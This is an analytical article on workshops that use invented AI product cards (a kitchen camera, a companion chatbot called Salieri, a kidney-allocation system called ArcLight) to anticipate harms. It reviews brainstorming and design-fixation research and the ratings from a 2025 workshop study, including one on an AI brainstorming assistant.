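# Workshops that use hypothetical product cards to anticipate AI harms

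## What a product-card workshop is and where its parts come from

A product-card workshop is a group exercise for anticipating how an AI product might affect people before anyone builds it. A small group receives a product card, a short written description of one AI product, usually invented. The organisers also give the group a role instruction, which is a direction to answer as someone in particular, such as an employee of the company or a user. The group then spends the session listing the product's benefits, its risks, and mitigations, which are steps that would make those risks less likely or less severe. "Impact" is the general word for any of the three.

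Suppose the text on the card is this:

> Larder is a camera and an app for people over seventy who live alone. The camera sits in the kitchen and records when its owner eats. If the pattern changes, the app calls a relative.

The organisers ask the group to answer as employees of the company that makes Larder. One participant lists as a benefit that a daughter who lives two hundred miles away finds out within a day that her father has stopped eating. Another lists as a risk that a man who fasts during Ramadan sets off a call to his son every afternoon and ends up eating in the bedroom, out of the camera's sight. As a mitigation, the group proposes that the owner see each alert first and have ten minutes to cancel it.

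The participants had to invent the fasting, the son and the bedroom, because the card's three sentences cannot describe a household. Creative latitude is how much organisers let participants invent about the product, the role, the people affected or the future.

### Assessing a product that does not exist

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) defines impact assessment as the systematic process of identifying an AI system's potential benefits and risks and the corresponding mitigations. Companies do it partly because the European Union's AI Act requires risk assessment for some uses of AI. Much of the work starts from documents about a finished model, reports of past incidents, or a settled design, all of which presuppose a system that is already fairly well defined. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) gives the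 usual argument for starting sooner, which is that developers commit resources as the work advances, leaving less room for basic changes. Letting Larder's owner cancel an alert takes one sentence at the card stage, but after launch it requires a new version of the app, and the relatives who bought it may object.

When a team starts early, there are no impacts to observe yet. Tantalaki and colleagues deal with this by using anticipatory governance, an approach from science and technology studies that they take from David Guston's 2014 account. It aims to get people to explore plausible impacts early, without trying to predict the future with certainty. Exploring is easy to confuse with forecasting because the two produce similar sentences. "Larder will drive fasting users out of their kitchens" is a forecast, and someone could mark it right or wrong a few years after launch. A group exploring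 plausible futures claims only that this could happen, given what the product does and how people live, and writes it down in case somebody wants to change the design.

A workshop claims only that a harm could happen, so a harm that never occurs does not count against it. The company may have read the list and moved the camera. But this weaker claim is also much easier to satisfy, since most of what a sensible adult writes about a kitchen camera could happen. A plausibility test can therefore filter out nonsense, but it doesn't show which of forty risks a company should spend money on. On their rating sheet, Govers and colleagues asked separately whether an impact could plausibly arise from the product and how likely it was.

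Tantalaki and colleagues suggest that experts may narrow the range of harms anticipated, because their judgement has biases, and that lay people may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. This is a reason to invite the public, but organisers do so to very different degrees. In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and the organisers made sure each group included at least two people with a background in computer science.

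### Brainstorming, and what goes wrong in groups

The group uses the card to brainstorm, usually in three stages that come from Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who popularised brainstorming. Govers and colleagues adapt these stages to impact assessment. Participants first generate impacts (ideate), then sort and group them (converge), and finally develop mitigations (decide). With Larder, the group would raise the fasting problem while ideating, might add it to a pile of notes headed "false alarms" while converging, and would come up with the ten-minute delay while deciding.

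Osborn also set rules for the session. Participants should aim for as many ideas as possible, the wilder the better. They should combine and improve one another's suggestions, and they should not criticise. He claimed in 1957 that under these rules "the average person can think up twice as many ideas" in a group as alone.

Psychologists tested that claim and found little support for it. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes the first trial, which Taylor, Berry and Block published in 1958. People brainstormed for twelve minutes, either in groups of four or alone. The experimenters then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone and removed the duplicates, forming a "nominal group" to compare with the real groups. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas. Diehl and Stroebe collected 22 such experiments. The nominal groups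 did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of only two, showed no difference.

There were three candidate explanations. Production blocking is the effect of having to wait while others speak. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of what others will think, which may keep people from offering their more original ideas even when the rules forbid criticism. Free riding is making less effort because one's ideas will be pooled with everyone else's. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Tübingen to measure how much each contributed.

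For the first experiment they recruited 48 boys aged 15 to 17 from a local school and gave them fifteen minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some sat in fours around a table and some sat alone. Half were told that the experimenters would assess each boy's own output, and half that only the pooled output counted. If free riding were the main problem, telling the boys they would be assessed individually should have closed most of the gap between groups and individuals. Groups produced an average of 32 ideas when they expected individual assessment and 24 when they did not. Four boys working alone produced a combined 84 and 65 in the same conditions. Whether the boys worked together or alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas, and the kind of assessment for about 8 per cent. The average quality of the ideas was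 similar in all conditions, so the boys working alone had more good ideas as well as more bad ones.

Evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged, reduced the number of ideas people produced, but it was hard to show that this explained the poorer performance of groups. Thirty-six male psychology students brainstormed alone, and those who believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, or that other students would watch the tape in class, produced about 26 ideas per topic, while the rest produced about 47. Diehl and Stroebe then recruited 64 psychology students, half of them women, and had some brainstorm alone and some in groups. In each setting, half of the students heard both threats and half heard neither. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if sitting in a group already makes people anxious, the threats should reduce output less in groups than among people working alone. They found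 no significant difference of this kind, but they admit that they could easily have missed one with only two groups in each condition.

In their last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe added turn-taking to solitary work, because they could not remove it from conversation. They asked 60 psychology students, 20 men and 40 women, how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some of the students sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights. When one of them spoke, a sensor turned on that person's light in all four rooms, and the light went off after a second and a half of silence. In two conditions, the students could speak only when all the lights were off.

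| Four people working for 15 minutes | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together, as an ordinary group | 55.67 |
| Apart, waiting for the lamps, hearing one another | 37.67 |
| Apart, waiting for the lamps, hearing nothing | 45.67 |
| Apart, free to ignore the lamps | 102.67 |
| Apart, no lamps | 106.00 |

Having to wait to speak cut students' output by more than half. Students who waited but heard nothing did about as badly as those who heard everything, so distraction and fear of the other members are unlikely causes. The groups also had enough time, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory and cannot develop new ones while they wait. They suggested letting group members write down their ideas.

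Each row of that table is based on three sets of four students, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The general finding has held up better. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2010) reviewed three decades of such research and still named blocking as the major cause of the loss.

This matters for product cards because Govers and colleagues cite blocking and evaluation apprehension as reasons to give a group a structured method instead of asking it to start from nothing. Diehl and Stroebe's results support that only in part. A structure relieves blocking if it lets people write at the same time. The workshops Govers and colleagues ran used two invented products, a chatbot companion called Salieri and a kidney-allocation system called ArcLight. One member of each team took notes for everyone, so people presumably still had to wait their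 turn much of the time. Nobody in the study worked alone, so nobody knows how many impacts the same people would have listed separately.

Asking participants would not settle whether they do better in groups. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx studied why people believe they do. According to a British Psychological Society summary, the researchers suggest that constant activity around the table makes members feel productive even when they contribute nothing. Some may also remember other people's ideas as their own.

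There is still a case for meeting. Govers and colleagues argue that a development team has to deliberate to understand what its product might do and to feel responsible for it, and a count of ideas does not measure that. This is a fair point, but it applies to people who will build the product. Strangers who meet for an afternoon to discuss an invented product have less to gain from deliberating.

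### Getting stuck on an example

Design fixation can affect a person who works alone. David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term in 1991 for "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer comes up with. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes the experiments, in which student designers worked individually on problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, half of the students received only the written problem, and the other half also saw a picture of an example design.

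Jansson and Smith had chosen examples with deliberate faults, some of which broke the terms of the brief. The coffee cup brief, reproduced in the catalogue entry *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, required a durable cup that people could use with one hand, without a straw or mouthpiece. Students who had seen a picture tended to repeat its main features, including the faults, even when told to avoid particular features. The effect appeared in four design problems.

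A different kind of warning may work better. Howard, Maier, Onarheim and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave three of the same problems to twelve teams of master's students. Teams that first had a lesson on fixation and its effects copied fewer elements than the control teams. A creativity technique called "Bad Ideas" increased copying.

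It is uncertain how far this carries over to a list of harms, because Jansson and Smith counted features of cups and racks. Crilly (2019) points out in *Creativity and fixation in the real world* that most research on fixation uses laboratory tasks with students, and that there are few detailed accounts of how it arises in working projects. Still, if the organisers of the Larder workshop warm the group up with a sample risk about hackers who watch the video, they should expect more risks about hackers. Under Crilly and Cardoso's broader definition, which doesn't require a picture, a designer is fixated when prior experience, knowledge or assumptions restrict the search without the designer noticing. By that definition, a group of software engineers who list only ways the camera could misread a meal is already fixated.

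Fixation is also easy to mistake for saturation, the point at which a group stops producing new ideas. A facilitator can notice saturation because the group falls silent, but a fixated group may still be writing busily.

### The Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

Both of the structured methods that Govers and colleagues chose were in use long before anyone applied them to AI. The Futures Wheel comes from futures studies, which develops methods for thinking about long-term change, and appears in the handbook that Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon edited for the Millennium Project in 2009. Empathy Mapping comes from *Gamestorming*, a 2010 book of workshop games by Gray, Brown and Macanufo. Govers and colleagues gathered 30 methods, mostly from the handbook and from collections by the United Nations and the British government. They dropped those that were not about the future, suited only narrow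 settings, could not be applied to a product or did not meet a criterion on the kind of thinking involved. From the remaining six, they picked the Futures Wheel because it considers effects across society and over time, and Empathy Mapping because it focuses on one person. Commercial risk-assessment platforms already sold both methods with built-in AI assistance, but there was no evidence from team workshops that this assistance improved assessments.

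To make a Futures Wheel, a group writes a change in the middle of a large sheet or digital whiteboard. For a product card, the change is that the product has become mainstream. The group asks, "If this trend occurs, what happens next?", and writes the answers around the centre as first-order consequences. It includes an answer only if every member agrees that it is plausible, which is called the Rule of Unanimity. The group then draws a ring around the answers and asks the same question about each one to find second-order consequences, then repeats this for a third ring.

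With Larder in the middle of the wheel, someone might propose that relatives telephone less often because they trust the camera to raise the alarm. The participants then ask what could follow from each consequence. Old people who live alone might speak to fewer people in a week, and some might then become depressed and visit the local surgery more often. The participants wait until the wheel is complete before colouring each item as positive, negative or neutral. They also add related benefits and risks, and write mitigations for the negative items. Because some of these are only distantly related to a kitchen camera, Govers and colleagues added the condition that a mitigation must be something that a company, public officials or the users themselves could reasonably do.

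The unanimity rule keeps irrelevant items off the board, but it also brings judgement back into the stage from which Osborn had banned it, and it lets any member veto a harm that only one person in the room has reason to know about. Under the rule, the group also judges only one link at a time. If each step in the Larder chain had an even chance of following from the one before, every link would pass as plausible, yet the surgery would see its extra patients in only one case out of eight. A third-order consequence can therefore be worth knowing about and still be improbable.

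In Empathy Mapping, the group chooses or invents someone with a stake in the product and fills in six fields about them, in a fixed order: what the person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. "Sees" covers news and public discussion of the product, "says" covers remarks to friends or colleagues, and "does" covers behaviour with the product itself. "Hears" covers what family, friends and the media tell the person, "thinks" covers private beliefs, and "feels" covers emotions, including what the person suffers or gains. A group that mapped Larder for a retired bus driver of 78 might write that he sees it in the chemist's window, says that his son bought it, does his cooking with a tea towel over the lens, hears that a neighbour's camera raised a false alarm, thinks his family no longer trusts him, and feels watched at breakfast. The group then does the colouring and the mitigations as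 before.

Govers and colleagues asked each team to map two people, the one its members could relate to most easily and the one they could relate to least. They supplied four characters of different ages, jobs and genders, which teams could alter or replace with their own. The second map is more interesting but less reliable. If nobody on the team has ever met a retired bus driver, for example, the map records the team's idea of one. Govers and colleagues warn that such characters should be designed to avoid stereotypes.

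### Where the card comes from

The workshop's methods come from futures studies, but the idea of including ordinary people comes more from participatory technology assessment. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences to inform those who have to decide about it, and the participatory kind includes members of the public in the work.

Cards have a separate history in design. In *The Moral-IT Deck*, Urquhart and Craigon (2020) list decks going back to Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt's 1975 cards for overcoming creative blocks. Such decks reached software design in the early 1990s. One of those listed, the Envisioning Cards, which Friedman and Hendry described in 2012, comes out of value sensitive design, an approach that makes human values such as privacy part of a designer's job from the start. Urquhart and Craigon's own deck contains ethical questions for technologists.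 They tried it in five workshops with 20 people from research and commercial settings, none of whom took part as members of the public. Cards give a group something to point at, sort and argue over, which seems to keep a discussion focused better than talk alone.

The cards in these decks contain questions, which designers apply to whatever they are working on. A product card instead describes a product, and the questions come from the Wheel, the map or the facilitator. Role-play is another part of these workshops, and it also appears in card games such as Judgment Call (2019), where players write reviews as imaginary users.

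Roy and Warren, whose 2018 review of design cards Urquhart and Craigon cite, found that cards can carry too much information or oversimplify it. A missing detail matters more on a product card than on a question card, because designers answering a question card know their own product, while participants reading a product card have nobody to ask. The three sentences about Larder leave out who pays for it, where the recordings go and whether the owner agreed to the camera. One group may assume that the son installed it in secret and another that the father ordered it himself, and their lists of risks will then describe two different products.

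## The Salieri and ArcLight workshops: the cards, the roles and the task

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran fifteen workshops on their two invented products in June and July 2025, in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Eighty-two people took part, in groups of four to seven. Each person attended one 105-minute workshop on one product and received £20.

The researchers were mainly interested in an AI tool they were building to help such groups, so they ran the fifteen sessions in three stages rather than as one experiment. The first two groups worked without AI and then described the help they would have liked. Three more groups tried an early version of the tool. In the last ten sessions, the researchers compared groups that had the final version with groups that had no AI.

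| Stage | Product | Methods | AI tool | Groups | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what groups need | Salieri | Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping | none | 2 | 12 |
| Trying the tool | Salieri | Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping, free-form | early version | 3 | 16 |
| Comparison | Salieri | Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping, free-form | none | 3 | 14 |
| Comparison | Salieri | Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping, free-form | final version | 3 | 15 |
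| Comparison | ArcLight | Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping | none | 2 | 11 |
| Comparison | ArcLight | Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping | final version | 2 | 14 |

Free-form brainstorming, in which people list ideas on a blank canvas with hardly any guidance, was the baseline for the two structured methods. Govers and colleagues left it out of the ArcLight workshops because both structured methods had already outperformed it in the Salieri workshops.

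In the last ten workshops, each combination of product, method and tool had exactly one group. For example, one group of four did the Futures Wheel on Salieri without AI. If one of them knew a lot about loneliness, no statistical test can separate the effect of that person's knowledge from the effect of the Futures Wheel.

### The two cards

Salieri's card describes a conversational agent that "uses text-to-speech and language processing to provide companionship and emotional support". ArcLight is a physical medical system that monitors kidneys and helps allocate them for transplant. Although the names are invented, the kinds of use are real. Govers and colleagues cite the Atlas of AI Risks, an online catalogue. According to Information is Beautiful Awards' *Atlas of AI Risks by Nokia Bell Labs*, it sorts more than 350 AI applications by their risk level under the EU's AI Act.

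The researchers wanted products from both of the risk levels that, on their reading of the Act, call for an impact assessment. Salieri represents limited risk and ArcLight high risk. One product is purely digital and the other is physical, and both raise social, ethical, technical and economic questions, giving groups plenty to write about. With only fifteen workshops to run, two products were about as many as they could manage.

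The products also differ in how familiar they are to participants, which may matter more than the legal difference. Govers and colleagues chose a companion chatbot partly because people with experience of AI would probably know Replika or Character.AI. Few people are as familiar with how a hospital decides who gets a kidney. If an ArcLight group runs out of ideas early, the reason may be that the product is physical, that the stakes are high, or that nobody at the table knows what happens between a donor's death and a recipient's operation. The lack of medical knowledge seems the most likely reason, but the design cannot isolate it because the products differ in all three ways at once.

 

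### A card with the risks already on it

Salieri's and ArcLight's cards describe a product and leave the group to work out the consequences. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) instead designed a short summary for people who have to judge a system that somebody else has already assessed. It lists the system's purpose and legal risk level, its benefits, its risks with mitigations, the data and models it uses, and where to report a problem.

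Twelve people in three focus groups (five AI developers, three compliance experts and four people from neither profession) worked out what such a card should contain. The researchers then tested a refined version online with 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public, selected to match the census by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails for or against a hypothetical supermarket system, one using a card and one using a full report. Two of the researchers marked the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails written from the card averaged 3.33, and those written from the report averaged 2.12. Members of the public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and they finished about a minute sooner with the card.

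Emails earned marks for covering risks, benefits, data and mitigations, all of which have their own place on the card. So the result is good evidence that people can find and use information more easily on a card than in a report. The study did not test whether they would notice a risk that the card leaves out. In a workshop, the risks on a card like this would act as seed material, meaning risks that organisers supply to start people thinking. Research on design fixation gives some reason to expect that a group would stay close to them.

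### Who was in the room

Govers and colleagues recruited 82 participants through mailing lists and posters at universities and companies. Of these, 43 per cent were researchers, 37 per cent came from the private sector and 20 per cent were students. The organisers did not require a degree, but every participant had one. The average age was 31, and only three participants were 45 or older.

Most participants knew AI well. The study's demographic table lists at least 67 people as "knowledgeable" or "expert" and nobody as having no knowledge of AI. At least 52 worked or studied in computer science, AI or data. Perhaps ten people had only a basic knowledge of AI, and they were the closest the study had to lay participants.

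The organisers required each group to have at least two people with a computer science background, to keep groups from being one-sided. The table shows only one person from that field in one of the early Salieri groups, although others in that group may have studied it before changing fields. The lack of a maximum was a more serious problem, because three groups consisted entirely of people from computer science, AI and data.

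One of those three was discussing ArcLight. In at least three of the four ArcLight groups, nobody came from health or life sciences. The study's eight participants from those fields were all in Salieri groups. A nephrologist or a transplant nurse could have quickly told an ArcLight group whether a worry was far-fetched, and could probably have added several that engineers would be unlikely to think of.

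Govers and colleagues wanted participants to stand in for the people who would design an AI product, not to represent the public. They point out that the participants' average age is close to that of Britain's IT workforce, which is 35. The recruitment makes sense for finding stand-ins, but the participants were strangers to one another, because the researchers avoided existing teams to keep old relationships from affecting the results. A real product team has a manager in the room and a launch date, and either could discourage someone from raising a worry.

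Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of people, which gives some idea of what the graduate groups may have missed. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, they held Futures Wheel sessions with 42 experts and 42 lay people on four AI uses, including a companion chatbot. They also had language models act as participants, and compared the risks the models listed with those the people listed. The experts named fewer risks than the models, and the experts' risks were usually less systemic, meaning less likely to spread through society, but raters judged them more probable. Lay people raised more emotionally charged concerns, which were also generally less systemic.

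In that study, both groups were compared with software, so the result is only indirect evidence of how lay people differ from experts. It is also not independent of the Salieri study, since Quercia is an author of both, as well as of the Impact Assessment Card study. Still, Salieri is a chatbot companion meant for people's feelings, so if lay people tend to bring up emotional harms, assessing it without them could miss some of those harms. Inviting them might not have produced a broader view of society, however.

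### A session from start to finish

A workshop began with a five-to-ten-minute demonstration in which the group practised its method on a driverless car. The group worked on Miro, an online whiteboard with digital sticky notes. Choosing an unrelated product was sensible, because a sample risk about chatbots would have given the Salieri groups their first idea. The car example may still have influenced them, since people who have just thought about crashes may look for malfunctions next and overlook the harm a companion chatbot can do while working exactly as its makers intended.

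The participants then picked a coordinator, who typed the group's notes and operated the AI tool if the group had one. They received the card, the instruction about their role and the criteria raters would later use to mark their work.

The next step depended on the method. With Salieri, Futures Wheel groups started from the statement that chatbot companions will become mainstream, and Empathy Mapping groups started from their two characters. Free-form groups spent the first half of the session listing whatever came to mind, and the second half sorting their notes into categories and adding more specific notes.

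Suppose someone in a Wheel group says, "People will cancel plans with friends to stay in and talk to Salieri." The coordinator types it on a note in the first ring. Someone else adds, for the next ring out, that the friends stop inviting these users. When the wheel is complete, the group colour-codes both notes as negative and writes a related risk, perhaps that Salieri encourages users to put off meeting people. The group might place this risk with other notes about isolation. Finally, the group needs a mitigation, such as having Salieri stop suggesting another chat when a user mentions plans that evening.

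The original remark was about friendship, and the process ends with a change to a chatbot's prompts, which is the workshop's purpose. But the second note, about the friends who stop calling, has no mitigation of its own, and a group with an hour and three quarters for the whole exercise may well decide it has dealt with the subject.

### The role

Govers and colleagues describe the role in two slightly different ways. In their account of the sessions, teams answered as developers at the company that makes the product. Under the looser instruction in the appendix, participants were to imagine themselves as workers at the company and use "creative liberties" in choosing their jobs.

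The difference could affect what people think of. Someone who chooses to work on Salieri's support desk might imagine a message from a widower distressed that an update has changed the voice he talks to every night. Someone who chooses to be a developer is more likely to imagine the update. The looser instruction gives a group an easy way to consider different perspectives if its members choose different jobs, but it doesn't require them to. Many participants already worked or studied in computing, so playing a developer took very little imagination.

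The roles also limited what participants could invent. They could choose their own job, and those who did Empathy Mapping could invent the people affected, but everyone played an employee of the company. Nobody played a patient, a regulator or a journalist, each of whom could object to ArcLight without having to think about its sales. Empathy Mapping brings in some of these outside perspectives, but only indirectly, since a graduate student in Oxford imagines being an ArcLight employee who is imagining a patient on dialysis.

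Every group received a company role, so the study cannot measure how the role affected the lists. Groups told to answer as themselves might have written much the same lists.

### Which risks the instructions let through

The organisers asked for risks that a team of developers could realistically address, each specific enough for another developer to understand on its own and build a remedy. They gave "mental health" as an example of a risk that was too vague, and "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as an acceptable one, because a developer could respond by having the chatbot slow the conversation down or prompt the user to reflect.

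This rule is useful because a list of words like "privacy" and "bias" gives a company nothing to work on, and people who have to write a full sentence are more likely to find out whether they have an idea. It also lets an outsider judge an item without having heard the discussion.

The marking criteria also put pressure on the groups, who knew that raters would score every item for plausibility, probability, uniqueness to the product, novelty and how easy it was to engage with or apply, as well as the size of each benefit, the severity of each risk and the effectiveness of each mitigation. Because the criteria rewarded both unusual ideas (through novelty) and expected ones (through probability), it is hard to say whether they made people's ideas more or less unusual overall. The prospect of being judged may also have reduced the number of ideas, as it did in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments.

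Sometimes only one person in a group might know about a harm. For example, a woman in an ArcLight group might have a sister on dialysis and say that patients will work out which readings move them up the transplant list, and that some will skip treatment to look sicker. This risk would pass the developer test because it is specific and a developer could respond by making the ranking less sensitive to a single bad reading.

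If her group is using the Futures Wheel, the Rule of Unanimity lets any other member veto her idea. Her evidence is years of conversations with her sister, and five software engineers may honestly doubt that anyone would take such a risk with their health. The rule does no harm if she persuades them or they give way out of politeness, as they may. But she has to argue for her idea, while a colleague who suggests a data breach does not. The rule applied to the six Futures Wheel groups. In the other nine, she would only have needed the coordinator to type her idea.

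An objection to the whole product meets a different obstacle. A participant might think no company should sell companionship to lonely people, because it will earn more the longer they stay lonely. A developer cannot fix that but can limit how many hours a day someone talks to Salieri, so the participant may put the objection on the board as "excessive use", with a daily limit as its mitigation. This is arguably worse than leaving the objection out, because anyone who reads the finished list will think the group solved the problem, even though the business model that worried the participant has not changed.

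The role of employee also makes the objection awkward to raise. Proposing to close the company means stepping outside the role-play, and most people who have accepted £20 to take part will not want to disrupt it.

The instructions did leave one way around this, because participants could suggest mitigations for public officials to carry out. A policy worker in one of the Salieri groups recommended approvals for chatbots like those of the FDA, the American agency that decides whether new medicines can be sold. Such a regulator could also refuse a product, so participants could put not selling Salieri on the board as a mitigation, provided that someone had first come up with a risk that suited a developer.

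For a team that has already decided to build something, these restrictions save a lot of time and have few drawbacks. They are more limiting when the decision is still open, which is when a product card is supposed to be most useful. Govers and colleagues did not run comparison groups with looser instructions, so it is unknown how many harms the restrictions kept off the boards. They did record the discussions, though, so someone could use the transcripts to count the harms that a participant mentioned but nobody wrote down.

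## What the Salieri and ArcLight teams produced

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) later used the Salieri groups' risks to start new groups off, and they print twenty of them in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. Some are technical, such as data breaches and outdated training data. Others concern users, who might become lonelier or might have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which Salieri might not be able to handle. A few concern society, such as new companies finding it harder to enter the market.

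One of the best entries is "Users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes." It is specific to companion chatbots, it can happen when the software works as intended, and a developer could respond by warning users before an update. "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively" are about as vague as "mental health", which the organisers had given as an example of what not to write. Twenty risks out of 244 are a small sample, though, and Zhou and colleagues may have shortened the wording. An AI tool may also have written a few of the twenty, because the 244 risks came from eight Salieri workshops and only five Salieri groups worked without AI, so at least three of the eight had the tool.

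### How the raters scored each impact

Govers and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had five of them rate each impact. Raters had to use AI at least three times a week and work in law or AI engineering. The researchers replaced anyone who missed an instruction planted to test attention or who failed to spot impacts unrelated to the product.

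| Scale | Points | What the rater judged |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1–5 | Whether the impact could arise from the product, or whether someone could carry out the mitigation |
| Probability | 1–7 | How likely that is to happen |
| Uniqueness | 1–3 | Whether the impact is specific to this use of AI |
| Novelty | 1–3 | How imaginative it is |
| Engagement | 1–5 | How easy it is to engage with or apply |
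| Magnitude, severity or effectiveness | 1–5 | How large the benefit is, how severe the risk is, or how well the mitigation would work |

The raters agreed fairly well. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 when all raters rank the items in the same order, was 0.71 overall. The scores therefore reflect more than individual taste, and are reasonable evidence that an outsider with some relevant knowledge finds an idea sensible and clearly put. This matters because a developer will have to act on the note.

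Five raters can agree and still be wrong, however. Even their scores on the probability scale are opinions, because nobody has launched Salieri or ArcLight and there is no record to check them against. The choice of raters is a more serious limitation for ArcLight, because the screening did not require any medical knowledge. A group of engineers could let through a worry about patients gaming the transplant list, and the lawyers and engineers who then rated it would be no better placed to judge it. A low plausibility score can mean that a harm is far-fetched or that the raters have never met anyone affected by it.

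The scales also overlap a little. When Zhou and colleagues had five AI ethicists rate the chatbot risks on similar scales, risks with high plausibility scores tended to get high likelihood scores too, while novelty fell very slightly as likelihood rose. A method could therefore score higher on plausibility and probability partly by collecting familiar risks, so it makes sense to look at novelty as well.

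### The Wheel, the map and the blank canvas

The averages below are for risks only. Severity and plausibility are out of 5, probability is out of 7 and novelty is out of 3.

| Product and method | Plausibility | Probability | Severity | Novelty | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salieri, Empathy Mapping | 4.03 | 4.98 | 3.61 | 1.90 | 78 |
| Salieri, free-form | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.34 | 1.79 | 67 |
| Salieri, Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 4.51 | 3.40 | 1.83 | 33 |
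| Salieri, Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 4.48 | 3.44 | 1.71 | 50 |
| Salieri, Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 28 |
| ArcLight, Empathy Mapping | 3.71 | 4.93 | 3.30 | 1.66 | 54 |
| ArcLight, Wheel, first ring | 3.79 | 5.09 | 3.95 | 1.93 | 14 |
| ArcLight, Wheel, second ring | 3.68 | 4.99 | 3.88 | 1.89 | 14 |
| ArcLight, Wheel, third ring | 2.72 | 4.13 | 3.52 | 1.84 | 6 |

The Salieri risks in this table add up to 256, but the six groups in the main comparison wrote only 176. The rest must come from the earlier Salieri workshops, some of which used the first version of the AI tool. These figures therefore mix groups with and without AI.

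For Salieri, Empathy Mapping ranked first on every scale, including novelty, so its groups were not just listing obvious risks. Thinking about one person probably helps, because a risk is easier to describe precisely when it affects a particular person. Raters may also prefer notes that mention a person.

The Futures Wheel did no better than free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas at producing plausible risks. Risks from the free-form groups averaged 3.72 for plausibility, slightly above even those from the Wheel's first ring. The Wheel's risks were only a little more severe than the free-form ones. For risks, the ratings therefore support the decision to replace free-form brainstorming with Empathy Mapping, but give little support for replacing it with the Wheel.

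Free-form groups did not use the Rule of Unanimity, yet raters found their risks at least as plausible. Participants who used the Wheel wrote some of their risks after completing it, when the rule no longer applied, which may have diluted its effect. But a rule that gives every member a veto should bring some visible benefit, and there is none here.

With ArcLight the order changed, and raters judged first-ring risks more severe on average than risks from Empathy Mapping (3.95 against 3.30). They also found the first-ring risks more novel and the two sets about equally plausible. Empathy Mapping still produced more risks, with 54 against 34 from all three rings combined.

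Only two groups used each method on ArcLight, so one unusually good Wheel group could have produced the whole difference. An organiser choosing a method for a medical product shouldn't rely much on it. If the difference is real, one possible explanation is that a map of one patient leads a group to list that patient's irritations, while the worst failures of a system that allocates kidneys affect everyone on the list. A simpler one is that engineers in their thirties can imagine a lonely person much more easily than a person on dialysis.

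### Whether the outer rings are worth the trouble

Plausibility fell with each ring for both products. Some decline is expected because a third-ring risk depends on two earlier steps. A rater who sees only the last step may reasonably be unsure whether a chatbot could cause sick leave, even if each step is sound.

The lower scores are not a fault in themselves, but if they were a trade-off for looking further ahead, the outer rings should have had some benefit, such as more severe or more surprising harms. For Salieri, severity rose from 3.40 to 3.46 across the three rings, too little to be meaningful, and novelty did not rise. For ArcLight, severity fell. Uniqueness also fell from the inner ring to the outer one, from 1.91 to 1.69 for Salieri and from 1.99 to 1.82 for ArcLight. This fits what tends to happen on a Wheel, where chains that start in different places end in the same few problems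 that many products could lead to, such as isolation, lost jobs or distrust of institutions.

Govers and colleagues did not ask raters how widely a harm would spread, which is the quality the outer rings are supposed to add. A third-ring risk might be worth including for its breadth, but these scales would not measure that. Remote harms can still have ordinary remedies, and Salieri mitigations became more plausible further out, from 3.42 in the first ring to 3.70 in the second and 3.86 in the third, though the last figure comes from only 19 mitigations.

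ArcLight's third-ring risks averaged 2.72 for plausibility, the only plausibility score in the table below the middle of the scale. There were only six of them, which suggests that the groups were running out of time, ideas or both. A group with an hour and three quarters would probably do well to finish two rings before starting a third.

### What the AI tool added

The tool was a panel beside the group's whiteboard that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, in the version dated 14 April 2025. The early version posted an idea every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when somebody clicked. It could give a hint of three to five words, write a new benefit, risk or mitigation, sort the notes on the board into groups, or look up real incidents related to them.

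| Ten comparison groups | Salieri with AI | Salieri without AI | ArcLight with AI | ArcLight without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All impacts | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The Salieri groups produced 48 per cent more impacts with AI than without it. Govers and colleagues report a 22 per cent increase for ArcLight, but their counts are 138 impacts with AI and 98 without, an increase of about 41 per cent. The 22 per cent figure matches the increase in benefits alone, from 27 to 33, so it is probably a mistake.

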